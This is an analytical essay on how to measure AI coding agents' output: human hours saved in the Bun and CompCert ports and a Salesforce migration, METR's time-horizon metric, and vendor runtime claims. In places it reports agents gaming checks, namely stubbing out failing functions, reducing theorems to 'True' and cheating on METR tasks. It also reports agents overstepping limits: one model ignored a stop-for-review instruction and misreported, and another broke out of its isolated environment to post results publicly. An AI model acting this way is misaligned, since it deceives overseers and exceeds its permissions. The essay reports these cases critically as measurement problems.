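Let H be the human-equivalent effort and P the hours that people spent on the build. Then

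net saving = H − P

replacement ratio = H / P

Suppose engineers would need 500 hours to write a program by hand. With agents, they spend 15 hours on the specification, 20 on tests, 5 on the harness, 10 on steering, 20 on review and 10 on repairs. P is 80 hours, so the net saving is 420 hours and the replacement ratio is 6.25. A ratio below 1 would mean the build took more human time than writing the program by hand.

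H and P have to cover the same work. If H includes the time to write tests, the time people spent writing tests for the agents belongs in P. If both the agents and the imagined engineers would start from existing tests, the time spent writing those tests belongs in neither. When a team uses one harness for ten builds, each build's P should include a tenth of the time people spent writing the harness.

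### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, with a package manager and other developer tools built in. In May 2026, agents translated its 535,496 lines of code (not counting comments) from the language Zig into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, reports that he was the only engineer supervising the port, which took 11 days from start to a fully passing test suite. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

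Sumner created Bun and wrote its first version alone in a year, so he is well placed to make that estimate. He also works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release Anthropic model for much of the port. He discloses this, but nobody independent has checked his estimate.

Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For most of the 11 days, he monitored their output and had Claude change the instructions when something went wrong. About two minutes into the first full run, agents began running Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so he had those commands banned. Later, agents told to make the code compile replaced failing functions with empty stand-ins, so he added a rule that reviewing agents should reject such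 workarounds. Each correction took little typing, but noticing the need for it required close monitoring.

Sumner does not give the total hours he worked, so the table assumes 12 hours a day for 11 days, plus the three-hour discussion. It converts his estimate to 6,240 hours at 40 hours a week. The table also includes a guess at the hours worked after the merge. In the eight weeks between the merge and his post, the team completed 11 rounds of security review and fixed 19 known faults that the port had introduced.

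| Assumption | H (hours) | P (hours) | Net saving (hours) | Replacement ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumner's estimate, only his time before the merge | 6,240 | 135 | 6,105 | 46 |
| The same, plus one engineer full time for eight weeks | 6,240 | 455 | 5,785 | 14 |
| The same, plus three engineers full time for eight weeks | 6,240 | 1,095 | 5,145 | 5.7 |
| Half of Sumner's estimate, only his time before the merge | 3,120 | 135 | 2,985 | 23 |
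| Half of Sumner's estimate, plus three engineers full time for eight weeks | 3,120 | 1,095 | 2,025 | 2.8 |

The net saving varies threefold across these rows, and the replacement ratio varies sixteenfold. Including one engineer's eight weeks of repairs lowers the saving by 5 percent but the ratio by 70 percent. An announcement that omits human work after the merge can therefore report a much higher ratio.

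The rows with three engineers are probably too harsh. Some of the work after the merge improved Bun beyond the old version, for example by making the program smaller. A manual port would also have introduced bugs, and it isn't clear whether Sumner's year includes the time to fix them.

Model fees also reduce the saving. The port used 78.6 billion tokens, which would cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. That would pay for about 1,150 hours of an expert's time at the $143.61 an hour that Kwa and colleagues use, more than eight times the 135 hours in the first row.

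Bun's team would never have spent a year on a rewrite, so the port didn't free three engineers for a year. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same kinds of bugs one at a time. Compared with that, the port required some weeks of the team's work plus the fees, and produced a version that fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig release. People are using the new version. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code in July and found a version of Bun newer than the latest numbered release.

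Bun also had a test suite of more than a million checks that did not depend on the language of its code. A port by hand would have used the same tests, so they belong in neither H nor P. A team without such tests would have to write them first, and could not expect the ratios in the table.

### CompCert4Lean

The port of the CompCert compiler from Rocq to Lean has a much more detailed record of its human supervisor's work. Wang and colleagues report that one of them directed the agents from 11 August to 24 September 2026. The agents ran in Codex with two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol at first and GPT-6 Astra from 17 September.

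CompCert's proofs depend on shared definitions, so a mistake in one definition can spoil the work of many agents. The project therefore divided the compiler into 166 units and had agents translate the definitions and theorem statements before most of the proofs. Other agents compared the translations with the Rocq original. In the first full review, they found 1,091 theorems whose statements the translating agents had reduced to "True". The code still compiled, so without the review, later agents could have trivially "proved" these theorems without establishing anything about the compiler.

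The port had 4,908 proof obligations, which are statements that need a proof. Agents working automatically had dealt with all but 471 when the expert stopped them. He finished the rest in guided sessions, each limited to one file. He chose the files, started fresh sessions when the context grew long and allowed longer timeouts, and the agents found the proofs.

The finished compiler passes all 139 applicable tests from CompCert's own suite. It also produced intermediate code identical to the original's at each of nine stages on 18,807 test programs. These results are strong evidence of a faithful translation, although there is no formal proof that the two versions are equivalent.

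The agents' work took 12,435 recorded sessions and 83.5 billion tokens. The true token total is higher, because about 3,000 sessions have no usable token count.

| Phase | Dates (2026) | Model tokens (billions) | Text typed by people (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the scope and settle risky design choices | 11–17 August | 9.09 | 3,920 |
| Translate definitions and theorem statements | 17–20 August | 2.16 | 2,433 |
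| Review and repair the translations | 20 August–2 September | 48.99 | 7,260 |
| Rebuild the proofs automatically | 2–21 September | 22.14 | 12,000 |
| Finish the remaining proofs in guided sessions | 21–22 September | 0.75 | 1,279 |
| Assemble and test the compiler | 22–24 September | 0.42 | 2,673 |

The amount of text people typed was not proportional to the work the agents did. Review and repair accounted for 59 percent of the model tokens but a quarter of the human text, while the last phase accounted for 0.5 percent of the tokens and 9 percent of the text. The total of 83.5 billion tokens therefore can't be used to estimate the expert's effort.

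Wang and colleagues also classified the 1,071 substantive messages that people sent during the project. Of these, 951 (88.8 percent) organised the work, for example by assigning proofs or scheduling reviews. Another 117 asked about or discussed technical matters, or approved agents' proposals. Only three gave technical direction.

One of the three was a suggestion for repairing the 1,091 empty theorems, and an agent corrected it. The other two concerned the register allocator, which decides which values a program keeps in the processor's fast storage. The expert first suggested using CompCert's allocator if the agents' prototype proved too hard to repair. Later he overruled an agent that proposed patching the prototype and asked for an allocator built like CompCert's. An agent then reported that the new allocator passed all 139 tests.

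### What a count of messages leaves out

The count of three technical directions understates the expert's role, partly because of how the paper defines its categories. Telling agents which theorem to prove next counts as organising the work, even if choosing the theorem takes expertise. Under another classification in the paper, 249 of the messages set or changed a plan, and 238 of those count as organisation. Agents first sorted the messages, and the project's owner then decided the boundaries between categories.

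The count also does not measure the expert's time. At about three quarters of a word per token, the typed text is about 22,000 words, which would take about nine hours to type. But the expert also had to read the agents' reports and decide what to do next. If each message took five minutes in all, P would be 89 hours. At 15 minutes it would be 268 hours, slightly more than a full-time job over the whole period. Wang and colleagues give no working hours, and they warn that message shares do not measure reading, thinking away from the keyboard, expertise or how much a message mattered.

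The human-equivalent effort, H, is uncertain too. Wang and colleagues estimate that the original CompCert took several dozen person-years, but nobody has estimated how long it would take to port it by hand, so the project's net saving and replacement ratio can't be calculated.

The small number of technical directions may also reflect the task. CompCert's design and proof structure already existed, whereas Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to invent both for xv6. They report being heavily involved in the design, and their thousands of prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper.

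A run with no messages can still need human work afterwards. After the port was finished, Wang and colleagues gave several models 24 active hours each to make the compiler produce faster programs. GPT-6 Astra worked on the Lean version without further human input, and the programs its compiler produced ran in 11.7 percent less time than those from the original CompCert. DeepSeek 4.1 Flash also improved the compiler, but it continued past a point where it had been told to stop for review, and its reports for the Lean and Rocq versions used different test procedures. The researchers had to measure its results again.

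### Person-days and calendar days

A person-day is one person's work for one day, so five people working for two days use ten person-days but only two calendar days. Dividing person-days by calendar days gives a number that looks like a speed-up but depends on how many people were working.

Salesforce (2026) reported on a team that moved 33 API endpoints, the addresses at which one program can request something from another, to a new system. The company estimated that the work would take seven person-days per endpoint by hand, or 231 in total. The team finished in 13 days, which Salesforce called eighteen times faster because 231 person-days divided by 13 days is 17.8.

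Salesforce says only that "the team" did the migration, not how many people worked on it or for how many days. If n people worked on it for all 13 days, they used 13n person-days, and the replacement ratio is 17.8 / n. That is 17.8 for one person, 5.9 for three, 3.0 for six, and about 1 for 18, at which point the migration would have saved no effort.

As a comparison of calendar time, the figure of eighteen is right only if one person would have done the whole migration by hand. A company would probably have split the work among several people, because endpoints are fairly separate. Three people sharing the 231 person-days evenly would finish in 77 days, so 13 days would be 5.9 times as fast.

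Other details could move the ratio in either direction. If the 13 days include two weekends, each person worked about nine days, and the ratio for a team of three would be 8.6. On the other hand, the team first wrote rules and reference examples for the agents and updated the rules after each round of review, and Salesforce doesn't say whether the 13 days include writing the first version of the rules. It also doesn't explain where the estimate of seven person-days per endpoint comes from. Across the company, developers completed 50.8 percent more work items each in April 2026 than a year earlier, which suggests the migration was an unusually favourable case.

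Press coverage added to the confusion. The Decoder's headline, *Salesforce claims AI agents cut a 231-day migration to 13 days*, turned 231 person-days into 231 days, although the article gives the correct unit further down. The Decoder also notes that nobody can independently verify the company's wider productivity figures.

### How often people have to step in

The ports of Bun and CompCert are single projects whose teams chose to write about them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the everyday work of the company's research staff, who use coding agents throughout the day. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours involved at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

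These tasks are far shorter than the Bun port. If agents often need help with an afternoon's work, a build worth months of human work would probably need some too, unless it has something like Bun's test suite to catch mistakes. OpenAI reports that agents need more steering on more complex tasks. It also reports that success rates generally rose between January and July, so the share of tasks that need help may already be lower for the newest models.

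The intervention rate has the same weakness as a count of messages, because one intervention could be a one-line correction or an hour of debugging. It also covers only successful tasks, although people spend time on failed ones. Suppose agents attempt ten tasks that would each take a person six hours, and people spend an hour supervising each one. If seven succeed, the agents have done 42 hours of human work with 10 hours of supervision, a ratio of 4.2 and a net saving of 32 hours. Counting only the seven successes would give a ratio of 6.

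OpenAI also reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight agent-hours, so the ratio does not measure how much human work the agents replaced.

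## What METR's 50 percent time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon is also measured in hours, but of human work. It is the length of task at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed half the time. People have often misinterpreted METR's chart of these horizons, according to an MIT Technology Review article summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

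METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) argues that agents often have the skills and knowledge for each step of a task but struggle to carry out many steps in sequence. METR therefore chose to measure tasks by the time a person needs, which is a rough measure of how long that sequence is.

### From task times to a curve

For the calculation, METR needs a suite of tasks and the time each one takes a person. It gets these times from timed contractors or, for many of the longest tasks, from estimates. In the original suite, the shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, took people seconds. Using examples to work out the rules for converting a data file took 56 minutes, and making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast took eight hours.

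An agent then attempts every task several times. Kwa and colleagues used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. Each run ends when the agent finishes or reaches a limit on tokens and time.

METR counts each run as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, it sets a pass mark from human performance. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, the pass mark is the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. Many tasks come in families of similar problems, and Kwa and colleagues weight each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

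METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100 percent on short tasks towards zero on long ones. Written in terms of time, the formula is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates for each agent. When t equals h, the fraction t/h is 1 and the chance of success is one half, whatever β is. So h is the 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

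The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two has the same effect on the odds of success as going from 10 hours to 20. To show how uncertain h is, Kwa and colleagues redrew the families, tasks and runs at random 10,000 times and recalculated h each time. The confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results.

### Why it is not a running time

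METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its current estimates, says that the time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long agents can act autonomously.

When agents complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people. They take fewer actions, look up fewer things and often write a program in one go. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the company that runs the model and with the agent's set-up.

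In a later post for METR, one of the original study's main authors describes the horizon as the amount of serial human labour, meaning work that one person does step after step, that a model can replace with a 50 percent success rate. A model with a five-hour horizon might finish a task that takes a person five hours in 20 minutes. It might also run for three days on a task it never completes, which would not lengthen its horizon.

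### One success on a 40-hour task

METR estimated, for example, that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The 80% horizon is the task length at which METR predicted the model would succeed four times out of five. METR added these figures in December 2025 and has since measured stronger models.

Those two points determine β. At 80 percent, success is four times as likely as failure, so (289/27)^β = 4. Taking logarithms gives β = 1.386/2.371, or about 0.585. The formula then gives the chance of success for any task length.

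| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |
| 167 hours (one working month) | 11% |

Success rates fall slowly as tasks get longer. A task more than eight times as long as the horizon still has a predicted success rate of 22 percent, so completing a 40-hour task would not have shown that Opus 4.5 had a 40-hour horizon.

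The 22 percent is uncertain because the confidence interval for the horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With the same β, those ends give success rates of 14 and 40 percent on a 40-hour task. The prediction also depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon was 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% horizon for the models Kwa and colleagues studied, but almost 11 times shorter for Opus 4.5. If the ratio had been 5, the predicted success rate at 40 hours would have been 14 percent instead of 22.

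There is also little data at the long-task end of the curve. The longest task in the original suite took people about 30 hours, so a prediction for 40 hours is an extrapolation. Because the formula has only two adjustable numbers, METR cannot fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that does better on very long tasks gets a flatter curve, which can lower its 80% horizon even if it has not become worse at short tasks.

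### Several tries at the same task

Builders often run an agent more than once and announce the attempt that worked. If every attempt at the 40-hour task had an independent 22 percent chance, the chance that at least one of four would succeed is

1 − (1 − 0.225)^4 = 0.64

or 64 percent. A model with a horizon of about five hours would then be more likely than not to produce one successful 40-hour build from four attempts.

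Attempts at the same task are not independent. A 50 percent success rate can mean that the model passes every task half the time, or that it always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest. METR reports that actual results fall between these two cases. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

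If the agent passes the mixed tasks half the time, its overall rate is 50 percent. If the attempts were independent, four tries would raise the rate to 94 percent. With GPT-5's pattern, four tries would raise it to just 65 percent, because they help only with the mixed tasks and a third of the tasks stay unsolved however often the agent tries.

Opus 4.5's chance of succeeding at least once in four attempts at the 40-hour task is therefore between 22 percent, if every attempt has the same result, and 64 percent, if the attempts are independent. The chance is closer to 22 percent if the model fails because it lacks a necessary ability, and closer to 64 percent if it fails because of occasional slips.

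Choosing among different projects inflates the result more than choosing among repeated attempts at one, because outcomes on separate 40-hour tasks are much closer to independent. If a company tried ten such tasks with a model that has a 22 percent chance of succeeding on each, it would have a 92 percent chance of at least one success to announce.

### Coherent tasks and piles of small ones

A build can also contain thousands of hours of human work without containing any long task. METR describes a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one in an hour. It wants its tasks to be coherent, meaning that nobody can trivially split them into independent pieces. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already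 failed.

The curve for Opus 4.5 predicts that the model would solve about 715 of the thousand one-hour problems. If they were treated as a single 1,000-hour task, the same curve would predict a 4 percent chance of success.

The published builds mix work of both kinds.

| Build | Work that splits into pieces | Work that resists splitting |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce migration | 33 endpoints | Writing the rules and reference examples |
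| Bun port | Translating 1,448 files | Making the translated files work together |
| CompCert port | 4,908 proof obligations | Choosing definitions that all the proofs share |
| gotree in MirrorCode | About 40 commands | The common code beneath the commands |
| Carlini's compiler | Hundreds of failing tests | Compiling the Linux kernel |
| jcc | Most of the 1,019 agent episodes | Dividing the compiler into modules that fit together |
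| xv6 verification | Proofs of single functions | Finding specifications strong enough for the final theorem |

Salesforce's migration is the closest case to METR's thousand problems. The length to compare with a time horizon is at most the seven days (56 hours) for one endpoint, rather than the 231 person-days for the whole project. It may be less if an endpoint can be split into parts.

Because the Bun port started from a finished design and a test suite, most of Sumner's estimated three developer-years consisted of many short translations. Getting the whole program to compile and pass its tests was harder to split into independent tasks, since a fault in one file can show up in another.

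If gotree's 40 commands were equally hard and fully separate, Epoch AI's estimate of 80 to 680 hours for the whole program would work out to 2 to 17 hours per command. The commands share code, so the longest connected task is longer than that, but it could be much shorter than the whole estimate. Claude Opus 4.7's rebuild of almost all of gotree therefore did not establish a time horizon of several weeks.

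Carlini's compiler project shows that work agents cannot divide among themselves can become divisible. The agents could split up hundreds of failing tests, but they could not split up the kernel until Carlini used GCC to find which files were at fault. This method needed an existing C compiler, which a team writing the world's first one would not have had.

The word "trivially" in METR's rule therefore matters a lot. People can split almost any large program once somebody has designed the parts and how they connect, and that design may be the hardest work. The root sessions did it in the jcc build, so jcc is better evidence of sustained work than its short median session suggests. We don't know how long a person would need for the planning alone, which is the time one would have to compare with a horizon.

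xv6 comes closest to METR's model of a long task, since each round of proof made sense only in the light of the last. But Kaashoek and Zeldovich did much of the design, so the project cannot show that agents would manage such a chain alone.

### Values above 16 hours

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task suite with a larger one, and the new horizon estimates generally stayed within the old confidence intervals.

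| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval or other qualification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | Original suite |
| o3 | 110 minutes | Original suite |
| GPT-5 | About 2 hours 17 minutes | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range the suite measures reliably |
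| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 to more than 270 hours | Depends on how METR scores cheating |

When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that long, and strong models complete most of the shorter ones, so the curve crosses 50 percent where there is hardly any data.

The estimate is unstable when few tasks lie near the crossing point. With Opus 4.5's steepness, a model that succeeds on half of its 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours, but if it succeeds on 60 percent of them, the formula gives 32 hours. With only ten tasks near the crossing point, one extra success can therefore double the estimate. The real fit uses all the tasks, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

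Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, makes the same point about Opus 4.6. She works at METR and does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few long tasks and their human times are more often guesses. She still thinks the progress is real. In January she had expected the best horizon to reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by early March she considered her forecasts much too conservative.

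Analysis choices also start to matter more. In March 2026, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in regularisation, a technique that keeps the fitted numbers from becoming extreme. The correction lowered the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and changed those of earlier models less.

Scoring was the main difficulty in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often with Sol than with any other public model it had tested in the same harness.

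METR's estimate for Sol ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counts runs in which the model cheated. No way of counting them is clearly right. Treating them as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved the tasks honestly. Treating them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding them probably leaves an unrepresentative sample, since a model has more reason to cheat on hard tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the prompt affects how often models cheat.

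*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) is METR's latest update. According to Newsroom America, it adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, and some that are more open-ended. The longer tasks should help with the shortage of tasks above 16 hours. But their lengths are estimates, so part of the uncertainty moves from the agent's success rate to the human time.

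METR has also begun to rely on other evidence. When it evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) tested the model on five hard tasks, including a constrained contest to train a small language model quickly.

### Clean tasks and people without context

The reference person in METR's measure is a skilled professional who is new to the task, such as a freelance contractor or a recent hire. On METR's own code, there was a 5-to-18-fold gap in time between contractors and maintainers, so a 16-hour horizon may correspond to one to three hours of a maintainer's work.

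METR's tasks are also less messy than most work, since each is self-contained, has a clear goal and can be checked automatically. Kwa and colleagues rated their tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as novelty and limited resources, and found that models did worse on the messier tasks even when they took humans the same amount of time. METR later found that performance dropped substantially when it judged the agents' output as a whole instead of using only automatic scoring.

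Time horizons also vary by field. Using the same method, METR found similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. Current agents are much better suited to building a compiler, whose input and output are text, than an app whose faults show up only on a phone. In at least one case, task length did not predict success. OpenAI found no correlation between success rates and the prices of freelance programming jobs, which are a reasonable stand-in for engineers' hours.

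Internal data from AI companies help show the gap between clean tasks and ordinary work. In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. A logistic curve through the two November figures, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, crosses 50 percent at a little over two hours.

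Naam makes this comparison at 80 percent success in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80 percent horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Estimates that other people have derived from a general index of AI ability are 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam concludes that charts such as METR's badly mislead readers about what AI can do in practice.

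Some of that gap comes from comparing different people. If OpenAI's estimates assume researchers who know the code, a two-hour task for them could take a contractor 10 hours or more. METR's last measured 80% horizon, four hours for Mythos Preview according to Naam, is 15 times the OpenAI figure, which is within the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and maintainers. But by October OpenAI's staff were using newer models than Mythos Preview, so those models' horizon on METR's tasks should have been longer than four hours. Differences in how well people know the code can explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

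Naam also points out that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. That evidence is weaker because OpenAI warns that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave agents as the models improved. If they moved to harder work, the success rate would understate progress.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful, though Newsroom America reports that the newest models came closer than those of a year ago.

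### From a build to a horizon, and back

How much should one successful build change an estimate of a model's horizon? It depends on how much more likely the success would be with a long horizon than with a short one. If β is 0.585, as for Opus 4.5, a coherent 40-hour task has these chances:

| True 50% horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 22% |
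| 16 hours | 37% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 167 hours | 70% |

A success is only 2.2 times as likely with a horizon of 40 hours as with one of 4 hours 49 minutes. If the two horizons were equally probable beforehand, one success raises the probability of the longer one from 50 to about 69 percent. This assumes a single attempt on a task that nobody chose because the attempt had worked. The evidence is weaker if the build is the best of several attempts.

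Results from several different tasks would be much stronger evidence. If a model completed five out of ten separate 40-hour tasks, that result would be about six times as likely with the longer horizon as with the shorter one. This is why METR runs a suite of tasks, and why a benchmark such as MirrorCode, which has many programs and repeated attempts, is more informative about a horizon than any announcement.

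One successful build shows that the model can do the work at least once with that harness and budget. A time horizon doesn't settle whether it can. METR's estimate applies to an agent, meaning a model together with its harness, and METR's runs stop at a token and time limit. The same model may get further than in METR's set-up if its harness restarts agents, has them review one another's work and uses billions of tokens.

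A horizon can give a rough chance of success on one coherent, self-contained task with an automatic check, as long as somebody can estimate how long a newcomer would need. That estimate is often the largest source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's estimate for gotree, for example, ranges from 80 to 680 hours. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon whose success rate falls with task length as steeply as Opus 4.5's, the formula gives a 28 percent chance of success at 80 hours and 10 percent at 680.

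A horizon does not show how many hours or tokens a build will use. It is even less useful for projects that would take people months, because METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve other people. None of METR's tasks has an agent exchange messages with a person during the work. A long horizon also does not mean that an agent is reliable. Some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98 percent or more, and a METR researcher estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks at each length.

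For a build made of many pieces, it makes more sense to apply the horizon to each piece. On a project of ten independent eight-hour pieces, an agent with Opus 4.5's curve would complete about four at the first attempt, and its chance of completing all ten would be about 1 in 5,000. Good tests greatly improve these odds because the harness can find the failed pieces and rerun them while keeping the successful ones. But retries recover only the pieces that the model sometimes gets right. If GPT-5's pattern holds, some pieces will fail every time, and the build will stop there unless a stronger model or a person takes over, as the expert did for the last 471 proof obligations of the CompCert port.

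## Whether a long run shows a large achievement

Runtime is easy to announce because it can be measured from a single run, whereas a success rate or a time horizon takes many runs to estimate. Since 2025, AI companies have cited longer and longer runs as a sign that their models can handle larger projects.

### What the companies announced

When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had observed the model "maintaining focus for more than 30 hours" on complex, multi-step tasks. The announcement names no task, test or number of runs, and Edwards (2025) also noted the lack of detail about the tasks in *Anthropic says its new AI model “maintained focus” for 30 hours*. According to Fortune (2025), the model built an entire software application with minimal oversight. Another press report, *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5*,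 adds that it wrote about 11,000 lines of code and stopped only when it had completed the task. The figure for Claude Opus 4, four months earlier, was seven hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's latest Claude model can work for 30 hours on its own* (2025).

In November 2025, OpenAI said in *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* that it had seen the model work on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations, fixing test failures until it delivered a successful result. The Decoder noted that OpenAI shared no details of this work. The announcement includes a video of the model reorganising Codex's own code, but OpenAI trimmed the video and sped it up, so it doesn't show how the model spent its time. METR evaluated the model independently, but focused on whether it could automate AI research or evade shutdown, not on whether the 24-hour runs succeeded.

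The 2026 claims describe longer runs, often in vaguer terms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it said they could work autonomously for longer than any earlier Claude models. It also relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that Fable 5 had done months of engineering in days, in a codebase of 50 million lines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a later model that works on ambiguous problems "for days" and checks its own work.

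Cursor's agents have the longest announced runtime. According to the newsletter The AI Report, they ran for more than three weeks and wrote over a million lines on single projects. Those two figures may come from different projects, since a Cursor executive said the 1.3-million-line browser took six days. The newsletter also describes an agent that migrated a whole codebase "without human intervention between checkpoints", so people may have intervened at the checkpoints. The agent added 266,000 lines and deleted 193,000, so the codebase grew by 73,000.

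### The argument behind a runtime claim

A runtime is only a duration. To treat it as a sign of ability, a reader has to accept an argument like this:

1. The system ran for N hours without human help.
2. It spent those hours on one coherent task.
3. The result met a stated standard.
4. A skilled person would need at least N hours for the same task.
5. So the system can do work that takes people N hours.

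The announcements best support the claim that the systems ran without help, but the persistence may come from the harness. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared single agents with teams of subagents on rebuilding whole programs. In some runs, whenever the agent stopped, the harness sent it the time remaining and a prompt to continue. Those runs lasted up to 20 hours because the researchers had set a budget of that length. With a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents, such a run cost about $500 on average, compared with under $20 when the agents could stop once they considered the program complete. An operator willing to pay can make such a run as long as they like.

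It is harder to tell whether the hours went to one coherent task. Sonnet 4.5 reportedly built a single application, which is a good sign. But at 10 tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, a model could write 11,000 lines in about 37 minutes. The other 29 hours must have gone to planning, testing, rewriting or waiting, and Anthropic published no record of how much went to each. The run produced about 370 lines an hour, similar to the roughly 330 lines per agent-hour from jcc's agents, so it wasn't unusually slow.

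An agent can also spend part of a long run on work nobody asked for. *Import AI 466* (Clark, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a model asked to train a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told the model to post its results only to Slack. The model instead followed the challenge's rules, spent an hour finding a weakness in its isolated environment, and posted the results publicly on GitHub.

The announcements offer little evidence that the result met a standard, apart from the model's own decision to stop, which is weak evidence. Lyu and colleagues found that a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent working on atlas, a program for managing database structures, stopped once its own checks passed, even though its program passed only 47 percent of the hidden tests.

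*FeatureArc* (2026) is a benchmark in which agents add features to software in stages. In 73.8 percent of stages, the agent finished with its own tests passing, but only 52.7 percent of those stages passed the hidden tests. The rate for all stages was 50.4 percent, so passing the agent's own tests was almost no evidence that a stage was correct. Mistakes also carried over between stages. Among stages where the agent's own tests passed, 28.7 percent failed the hidden tests if the previous stage had passed them, and 75.5 percent did if it had failed. This is worrying for a build that lasts days, because it has many stages. Some failures were less serious than they sound, since 18 percent of the failed stages failed because the hidden tests would not compile, often because of a missing name or a wrong type.

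*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) describes a stricter check for unattended work. An agent receives 20 requests, one after another, on the same code and never learns whether its work passed. After each request, a separate program runs the hidden tests for that request and all earlier ones. It records a "silent miss" when the agent submits work that fails, and a "regression" when something that worked before stops working. None of the companies published figures like these with their runtimes.

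None of the announcements that gave an hour count estimated how long a person would have needed, but the application Sonnet 4.5 built in 30 hours would probably have taken a person longer. Scaling Epoch AI's estimate for gotree from 16,000 lines down to the application's 11,000 gives 55 to 470 hours. This assumes that the application was as hard to write per line as gotree, though many applications consist largely of routine code. OpenAI didn't say what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max built, so no similar estimate is possible, and the work could have taken a person an afternoon or months.

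Even if all four premises held for one successful run, that success alone would not be enough to support the conclusion, because a model with a time horizon of a few hours can sometimes complete a 30-hour task.

### Nineteen days and fourteen hours

MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild existing programs without seeing the source code, has produced both a very long run and a short one with a known result. To show how much the benchmark lets agents spend, Epoch AI reports that a run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days without human intervention and cost $2,600. Epoch AI does not name the model or the program, or say how many tests the result passed, either there or in its newsletter.

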